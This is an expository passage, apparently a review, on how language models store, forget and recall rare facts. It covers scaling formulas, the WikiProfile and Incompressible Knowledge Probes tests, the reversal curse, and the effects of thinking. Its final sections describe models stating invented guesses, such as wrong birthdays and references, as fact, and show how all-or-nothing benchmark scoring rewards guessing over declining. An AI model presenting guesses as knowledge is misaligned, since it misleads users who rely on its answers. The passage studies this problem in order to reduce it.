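But lack of room cannot be the whole explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Yet Wikipedia supported only 25% of what Llama 3 8B wrote about obscure rivers. The 14 billion figure is a rough guess based on word counts, but the model's shortfall is large. A likelier reason is that the 2-bit figure applies when a model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and rare facts appear far less often.

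### What remains after one sighting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learned and forgot individual facts. They took saved versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, continued training them on ordinary text, and inserted 120 descriptions of invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. A third of the descriptions appeared once, a third ten times in the same words, and a third ten times in different words. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, and each step covered about 4 million tokens. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences, such as "Zorgon's leadership" in a sentence about political reform on Mars.

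Each sighting raised the probability at once, and it then sank as training moved on to other text. The decline was steep at first and slowed down. If R is the share of the gain that remains after t steps, then

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁),

where a was about 0.2 to 0.25 for the larger model, both on the original sentences and on paraphrases of them. With a at 0.23, a gain that is still 80% intact after 10 steps falls to 57% after 100 steps and to 34% after 1,000.

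Each time a model sees a fact, the correct answer becomes more probable, but this gain fades. A common fact reappears before much of the gain is lost, so the gains add up until the correct answer becomes the most probable one. A rare fact may lose the whole gain before it next appears. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a learnability threshold, an interval between appearances beyond which a model never learns a fact, however long it trains. By extending their fitted lines, they estimated that the gain would vanish after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens for the larger model and, in most cases, after 13 to 135 billion for the smaller one. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear at least 74 times, evenly spaced, in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3.

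The threshold is a hypothesis, because the researchers measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens and the lines extend more than ten times beyond that. If forgetting levels off later, a few widely spaced exposures to a fact could still have a lasting effect. A model also has little time to forget a fact that appears shortly before training ends. Gottesman and colleagues tracked facts through the training of their own models and concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. They suggest that when a fact first appears and which names the text uses for its subject also matter.

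The experiment also separates the effect of model size from that of more training. The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion, but a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. More text thus seems to help by providing more exposures, not by making the model learn faster from each one. Repeating a description word for word gave larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but these gains faded faster, and the two methods ended up about equal.

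### Facts that share the same parameters

A model stores many facts in the same parameters, so learning one thing can disturb another. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing the biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for each useful one. After 100 presentations of each useful fact, the models had stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. Even after 1,000 presentations, they had stored 1.3 times less than models trained with only 100 presentations and no junk.

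The researchers then put a marker at the start of every useful text, similar to the site name on a web page. This reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker didn't change the number of parameters, so the model had room for most of the missing facts even without it. The junk had apparently interfered with learning them, and the marker made it easier for the model to tell useful text from junk.

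Common knowledge can also suppress a model's recall of rarer facts on the same subject. Smith and colleagues cite work on this effect, called "knowledge overshadowing". GPT-4's mistake about the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, may be an example, since web pages probably mention Trinity together with Balliol, its neighbor, far more often than with Churchill College in Cambridge.

Researchers often describe this sharing as superposition, in which a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A space with N dimensions has room for only N directions at right angles to one another, so a model that stores more facts than that must let their directions overlap. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% when N is 10,000. Because of this overlap, other facts add noise when the model retrieves one. A fact with a strong signal stands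 out from the noise, but the signal may be too weak for a fact the model has seen only a few times.

### A formula for size and rarity

Smith and colleagues turned this picture into a formula. They assume that the strength of a fact's signal is a power of its frequency f, written here as f^b, and that the number of usable dimensions grows with the parameter count P as P^g. The noise is then proportional to P^(−g/2), and the model recalls a fact only if

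f^b > P^(−g/2).

Facts within a topic follow a power law, so the fact at rank k has a frequency proportional to S^δ / k^z. Here S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and z is the exponent of about 1.23 that the researchers measured for scholarly topics. The exponent δ is below 1 because new papers tend to add new facts instead of repeating old ones. Putting this frequency into the condition and solving for k gives the rank of the rarest fact that the model still recalls:

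k ∝ S^(δ/z) · P^(g/(2bz)).

The logarithm of this rank is a weighted sum of log S and log P. A model can't recall more than all the facts in a topic, so the researchers pass the sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

with α, β and γ estimated from data. A larger P lowers the noise, and a larger S strengthens the signal.

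The derivation rests on assumptions that can't be tested separately with the data. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function for convenience and say that other theories could lead to a similar curve. S is only a rough proxy for how often a single fact appears in the training data.

To test the formula, the researchers asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy and health to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system looked up every reference and compared its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the real record, subtracting points for details that contradicted it. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant. The quality score is the product of the two results and ranges from 0 to 1. Four human reviewers also rated whether references were real, and 94% of their ratings matched the lookup system's. One of the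 researchers co-founded the company behind that system, so the other four ran this check without him.

The main fit used 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Dense models apply all their parameters to every word. With P in billions, the estimates were α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. The formula explained 60% of the variance in quality across models and topics. Model size accounted for 42 percentage points of this, and topic frequency added the other 18.

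Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05, although they are the same size. Within the Llama family, a difference that large would take more than ten times the parameters.

Larger models recall more obscure papers when they give references. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named, the median had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same trend held across ten models from four families.

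Increasing a model's parameters by a factor of about 2.3 should let it do as well on a topic with 1,000 papers as it did on one with 10,000. This estimate treats the logistic curve as a straight line, which is nearly true in the middle of its range. Smith and colleagues report that quality rises by 0.224 for every tenfold increase in parameters in the Llama family, and falls by 0.080 across all four families when a topic becomes ten times rarer. Offsetting that loss takes an increase of 0.080/0.224 = 0.36 in the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, which is a factor of 10^0.36, or about 2.3.

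The two slopes come from different fits, one within a single family and one across families, so this is only a rough estimate. The joint formula gives a similar answer, 10^(0.46/1.48), or about 2.0.

A model must be much larger to score well on a topic than to score moderately. By the joint formula, a model needs about 41 billion parameters to score 0.5 on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and about 1.1 trillion to score 0.5 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The second topic is 38,000 times rarer and needs 27 times as many parameters. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 on either topic takes 30 times as many.

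Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.9 on the rarest topic, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are far outside the range of the fit. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.43 on the rarest topic and 0.90 on climate change.

### Where the quadrillion came from

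Kandpal and colleagues made a far more discouraging estimate in 2022. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). They then extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people, or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives the answer as a quadrillion parameters (10^15), but a later section gives it as more than a quintillion (10^18).

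The smaller of these numbers is 5,700 times the parameter count of the largest BLOOM model. In an extrapolation that long, a slight change in the slope or target can change the answer a thousandfold. A line that fits well between 560 million and 176 billion parameters is weak evidence about what happens at a quadrillion.

The quadrillion and the factor of 2.3 also measure different things. Smith and colleagues' slopes show how much larger a model must be to keep the same score on a rarer topic, whatever that score is. Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model must be to reach a high score on rare questions. That target was unusually high, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and the trained system could retrieve documents, while BLOOM had to answer from memory.

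The tasks also differ. A model that lists ten references can choose the papers it knows best, whereas answering a question from Natural Questions requires one particular fact. Kandpal and colleagues found similar straight lines for GPT-Neo models and for TriviaQA questions. Each implied a dramatic increase in size, but the exact increase varied with the combination of models and questions. The two papers still agree that reliable recall in the long tail takes a very large increase in size.

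### Whether newer models store more facts per parameter

If better training could pack more facts into the same number of parameters, these estimates would soon be out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li published in April 2026 and later revised, examines whether it can, using facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. For instance, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, and better reasoning does not reduce that number.

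The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote many of the easier ones, and most of the harder ones come from Wikidata or from records of computer science researchers. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six missed. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 7 includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into.

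Bojie Li ran the test on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy over the seven tiers closely followed

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions, with an R² of 0.91. The line gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. The gain from a tenfold increase in size differs greatly between tiers:

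| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Even small models answer most tier 1 questions, so larger models have little room to improve there. Almost all open-weight models are still too small for tier 7. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Smith and colleagues' formula, and the average of seven staggered curves is close to a straight line. The overall gain of 16 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. Larger models eventually answer questions in the harder tiers. GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, answered 67% of tier 6 questions correctly.

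Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Their total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per word (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), which suggests that facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that this contrast is partly an artifact, because most of these models use a similar number of parameters per word. In the first version of the test, using the number per word instead of the total increased the typical error in predicting a model's size by only about 13%.

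Part of the relation to model size may come from how Bojie Li selected questions. Li dropped a question if a smaller reference model answered it correctly and a larger one missed it, which removed about 15% of candidates. This rule was meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it also removes sound ones about facts that the smaller model had stored and the larger one had not. As a result, the six reference models are certain to rank in order of size on the remaining questions. Five of them are among the 93 models in the fit, and other models with similar training data may lack the same facts.

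*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an R² of 0.907 when predicting each model's result from a fit to the other models. This supports the paper but is not conclusive, because any reference model left out of the fit was still used to choose the questions. Scoring all the models on the dropped questions too would be a more direct check.

Other evidence suggests that the relation is real. Size explained 90% of the variance among ten open-weight models on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions. It also explained 79% of the variance in average quality among the 16 models in Smith and colleagues' study, which did not filter its topics this way. The general trend is more reliable than the exact figure of 0.91.

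Sturb and LawrenceC found other problems in the first version. Its scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, which contradicted the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more. They also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty and 89 questions, and estimates GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters.

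The result on progress over time has held up better. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers had estimated that the number of parameters needed for the same performance halves every three and a half months. At that rate, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

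Reasoning did improve at a fixed model size, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rising by about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 can reason better than a much larger one from 2023 and still be no better at recalling obscure facts than an old model of its own size.

Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result by comparing models only within the same company or family, leaving out the open-weight reference models, and changing the scoring. The trend stayed close to zero each time. The filter is also unlikely to explain the result, because the larger reference models are generally newer, so any bias it introduces should favor newer models.

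Newer models showed no gain under either version of the score. The revised version counts declining to answer as a failure, so it could hide a gain in knowledge if newer models decline more often. But the first version favored models that decline, because it penalized wrong answers.

A small improvement remains possible, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year. A model would gain as much from having 1.8 times the parameters, whereas halving the required parameters every three and a half months would reduce them elevenfold in a year. The hardest questions also cover a narrow range of subjects, with 259 of the 600 in tiers 5 to 7 asking about computer science researchers. A gain in some other kind of rare knowledge could therefore have gone unnoticed.

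## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but doesn't recall it when asked that question. Accuracy scores count both failures the same way, but the remedies differ. Missing facts require a larger model or more training text, while a different prompt or some further training may be enough to get the model to recall facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a test of Wikipedia facts, to measure how often each failure occurs.

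### Ten questions about each fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected them, wrote the questions, and dropped any question for which a web search found more than one answer. After a partial check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten questions.

One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two questions test encoding. One gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and has it continue. The other gives it nearly the same text, then asks for the bassist's name. Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday language, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed with the others. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions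 of those four.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. With c correct and i incorrect answers, a question's grade is

g = c / (c + i),

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or can't be judged. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without thinking, to keep models from working out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking. The combinations give five knowledge profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three models.

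| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

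The strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Even with thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall roughly 16% of the facts, although it encodes three quarters of those. GPT-5.2 encodes 92%, so newer models do not always encode more.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But recall failures can only occur on facts that a model encodes, and the smallest Gemma encodes very few. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 90% to 41%, so the larger models were better at recalling what they had stored.

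### How much of the gap comes from recall

Rare facts are the fifth whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, and popular facts are the fifth whose pages had the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking.

Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate gives the share of all facts that the model both encodes and recalls directly. This share is 59.8% for rare facts (0.945 × 0.633) and 84.2% for popular ones (0.995 × 0.846), a gap of about 24 points. If the model encoded popular facts only as often as rare ones but still recalled 84.6% of those it encoded, the share for popular facts would be 79.9% (0.945 × 0.846). The difference in encoding therefore accounts for about 4 points of the gap and the difference in recall for the other 20. Changing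 recall first instead attributes about 3 points to encoding and 21 to recall.

The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which failed to store many of the rare facts.

The direction of a question affected recall, but switching between Wikipedia's phrasing and everyday phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The result for phrasing is evidence against the idea that rare facts are harder to recall because the model has read them in only one or two wordings.

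### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned that A is B often cannot answer a question about B with A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 phrasings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts that contained the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts that contained the name. When the training sentences put the name first and the prompt contained the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

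This failure does not occur when the statement is in the prompt, so it concerns what models retain from training. It also seems to affect real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of a set of celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked it to name the parent's child, and it answered correctly only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have failed in some cases because it was trained not to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

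A likely cause is that most language models learn only to predict the next word from the words before it. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce Pfeiffer after Cruise, but not Cruise after Pfeiffer. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks within a text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023).

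More training text does not remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. A common fact will usually appear in both orders, but a rare fact may appear in only one. They propose training on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. With the same amount of computation, this did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary training.

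The effect is milder in WikiProfile. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, the difference largely disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions and only fail to produce the answer.

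The multiple-choice result does not quite show that the model has a stored link from Bobby Paterson to his band, Love and Money. When the band is one of the options, the model can check whether Paterson was its bassist, which uses the association in the direction it learned, from band to member. The result does show that the model has enough information to pick the right answer from a list of candidates. Thinking may help by letting the model write such a list itself.

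### What thinking adds

Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it did not encode. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose from 63% to 83% for rare encoded facts and from 85% to 96% for popular facts. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

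Models trained to think usually became more consistently correct when they did so. More varied answers alone would not have that effect, although they could produce the gains described above, since a model that tries more names will sometimes hit the right one. By contrast, Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, more often gave at least one correct answer in eight but were less often right nearly every time.

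Questions like the one about the bassist have no steps to work through, so it is less obvious why thinking should help with them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) propose two mechanisms in *Thinking to Recall* and test them with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions.

The researchers call one mechanism a computational buffer. Each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, even if the text is meaningless. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the gain does not come only from switching the model into thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, filler helped up to about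 2,000 tokens, and longer filler reduced the benefit.

The other mechanism is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to produce. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was switched off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking on each question, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

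Whether filler or related facts help more depends on how success is measured. When the model answered once, filler alone provided most of the gain from ordinary thinking, which reached 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to related facts, but they measure it mainly by whether any of up to 100 answers is correct.

Priming can also mislead a model, because the model may invent the related facts. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 32% of the time when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because models make more mistakes on hard questions, both in the thinking and in the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, a smaller difference remained.

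### Whether the encoding test measures storage

The Wikipedia passage in the encoding test might help a model infer a fact it has not stored. The text about Love and Money gives the band's city, its founding year and the names of three other members, which narrows down the possible bassists. Gemini 2.5 Pro screened out facts it judged easy to guess, but it may have missed some. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not make the answers obvious to every model, but a stronger model can infer more from the same clues.

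Thinking recovered far more of the facts that the test classed as encoded than of the others, which offers some support for the test. But this would also happen if the test picked out facts that are easy to infer, since thinking helps with inference too. A better control would use passages about events after a model's training, which would show how often the model can complete a passage without having stored the fact.

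In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer, which may be a few letters or a whole word. For answers longer than one token, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. But the hint also carries information, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P may guess Paris.

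To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their hints, so that each model continued once from the right start and once from a wrong start it had considered about equally likely. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's own likely candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also found that when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a hint, it could reach the right answer to 77% of the questions that the hint had helped it answer correctly, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. Hints therefore do bring out stored knowledge, but the modest preference for the right start suggests that guessing also plays a part, and a passage of a hundred words leaves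 more room for guessing than a single token.

WikiProfile's test for knowledge is also stricter than its test for encoding, since it requires correct answers to all four questions rather than at least one of two. Suppose a model answers any question about a rare fact correctly 89% of the time and any question about a popular fact 96% of the time, with or without the passage, and each result is independent of the others. It would then encode 98.8% of the rare facts and 99.8% of the popular ones, but know only 63% and 85%, so the scoring rule alone would widen a 7-point gap to 22 points. The 63% and 85% almost match Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates, even though recall is no harder than encoding in this example.

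Answers about the same fact are not independent, especially when two questions differ only in wording, so the effect in WikiProfile must be smaller. GPT-5 met the four-question standard for knowledge on about 65% of its encoded facts but passed both direct questions on 83%, so about half of its apparent recall failures come from adding the reverse questions. On the other 17%, it could answer when given the passage but failed at least one direct question without it. Calderon and colleagues also tried stricter pass marks, up to requiring every gradable answer to be correct, and found that the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

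Recall failures are therefore real, but the split of 4 points for encoding and 20 for recall probably overstates them, because guessing from the passage makes encoding look more complete than it is and the four-question rule makes recall look worse than it is.

### Facts too obscure to be stored

Even the least-viewed fifth of WikiProfile's pages is well documented compared with most rarely discussed subjects. Each fact comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page. That paragraph has at least 50 words, and other websites often copy it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded so that they could measure encoding even in small models. By contrast, most rivers in Wikidata have no English Wikipedia page, so a 95% encoding rate for WikiProfile's rare facts does not mean that models have stored 95% of what people have written about those rivers.

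Models still seem to miss much more obscure facts because they haven't stored them, as the link between model size and accuracy in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests. In that test, thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and didn't help in the hardest tier. If models had stored many of the hardest facts, thinking should have helped them recall some, as it did in WikiProfile. However, the level of obscurity at which storage becomes the limit varies by model. Thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy in the second-hardest tier from 16.5% to 46.4%, so this very large model had apparently stored many of that tier's facts but couldn't recall them without thinking.

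These findings are consistent with each model recalling its most common facts directly, needing help to recall less common ones, and not having stored the rarest. Larger models store rarer facts, so a larger model may fail to recall a fact that a smaller model never stored. Gemma 3 27B fails to encode 23% of WikiProfile's facts, compared with under 2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Training a model to recall better should then help less with rarer facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found some evidence of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, where they rewarded models for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy rose by 9.9% on TriviaQA but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts. Some of that difference may come from practice on TriviaQA's style of question.

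Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained Qwen3 8B on a different set of questions, first to write facts that connect a question to its answer and then to answer directly. The model could also see a few retrieved statements that did not contain the answer. Its accuracy with thinking rose from 60.1% to 62.3% on TriviaQA, but only from 22.3% to 22.5% on PopQA, which contains many rare facts.

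## Guessing, declining or searching when memory fails

A model that can't recall a fact may say so, look it up if it has a search tool, or guess. Guesses are hard to spot because they read like answers from memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such false statements, presented as fact, hallucinations.

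### Estimating how many facts are missing

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some hallucinations have a statistical cause that cleaner training data would not remove. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". The argument concerns base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

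The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we delete one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. A new statement from the same sources is in the same position as the deleted one, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthday the training text lacks. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often a question will be about a fact that the text doesn't contain.

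A base model will usually answer a question even when it doesn't remember the fact, because it imitates its training text. Writers who mention someone's birthday nearly always give the date, and few write just to say they don't know it. So the model also gives a date for an unfamiliar name, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues describe this imitation as calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, they take all the replies with a model probability above a certain threshold and define δ as the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by scaling these probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make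 no errors, but its δ would be very large.

The researchers get from calibration to an error rate by using the model as a checker that accepts any reply it gives a probability above the threshold. They imagine testing this checker on an equal mix of true replies and random false ones, and prove that the model's own error rate is at least about twice the checker's, minus δ. For the 20% of birthdays missing from the text, nothing separates the true date from the others, so the checker is wrong about half the time. That is about 10% of all cases, so the model's own error rate is at least about 20%, minus δ.

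The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of singletons, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The two correction terms are then 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would do almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% here. The result needs a lot of data. With only 10,000 statements, the last correction term alone would be 0.9, and the formula would rule out nothing.

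The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that people ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. That is plausible for the first two, but the error rate could well be lower if users mostly ask about famous people. The 2023 version used a simpler setting without questions and needed assumptions about how probability is spread over unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these assumptions, the bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough.

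The singleton share is best treated as a minimum. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear several times. Their example was references to papers, since even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's website and in several indexes. Yet Smith and colleagues' tests showed that models often invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. Another likely cause is the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured, because a model can forget a fact that appeared five or ten times in its training data.

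The bound also does not apply to finished assistants. Developers train these further after pretraining, which made GPT-4, for example, less calibrated. Hallucination is avoidable in principle, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Obscure items and invented ones

Models decline more readily when the subject of a question doesn't exist than when it is real but obscure. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about real artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and 50 about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. They then asked the same questions about artworks and papers they had invented. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give false answers about the real ones.

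Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training text, which may be enough to prompt a model to guess but not enough for it to guess correctly. They did not check the training text, so this is a hypothesis. If the pattern is general, tests with made-up names will overstate how well a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, because it fails to do so on real but rare subjects. Thinking first helped GPT-5.2, which then declined considerably more often, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models did not show this effect.

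### How scoring rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guessing model wins by 64 points to 60, although it also makes 36 false statements. Even guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores zero, so declining never improves a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used this all-or-nothing grading. They argue that hallucinations persist largely because developers choose models and training methods by such scores.

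A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and declining is worth 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p > L/(1 + L).

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty has to be L = t/(1 − t). The table applies this to the two models above.

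| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm but one about an elevator's load limit may be dangerous. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried reducing hallucinations by having the model answer twice, compare the two answers and decline if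 they disagree.

Without a stated rule, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the researchers used a different technique, having the model pick the better of its two answers. When the penalty was 3 or 9 and the models answered only once, all four scored below zero. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were badly overconfident even with the penalty stated.

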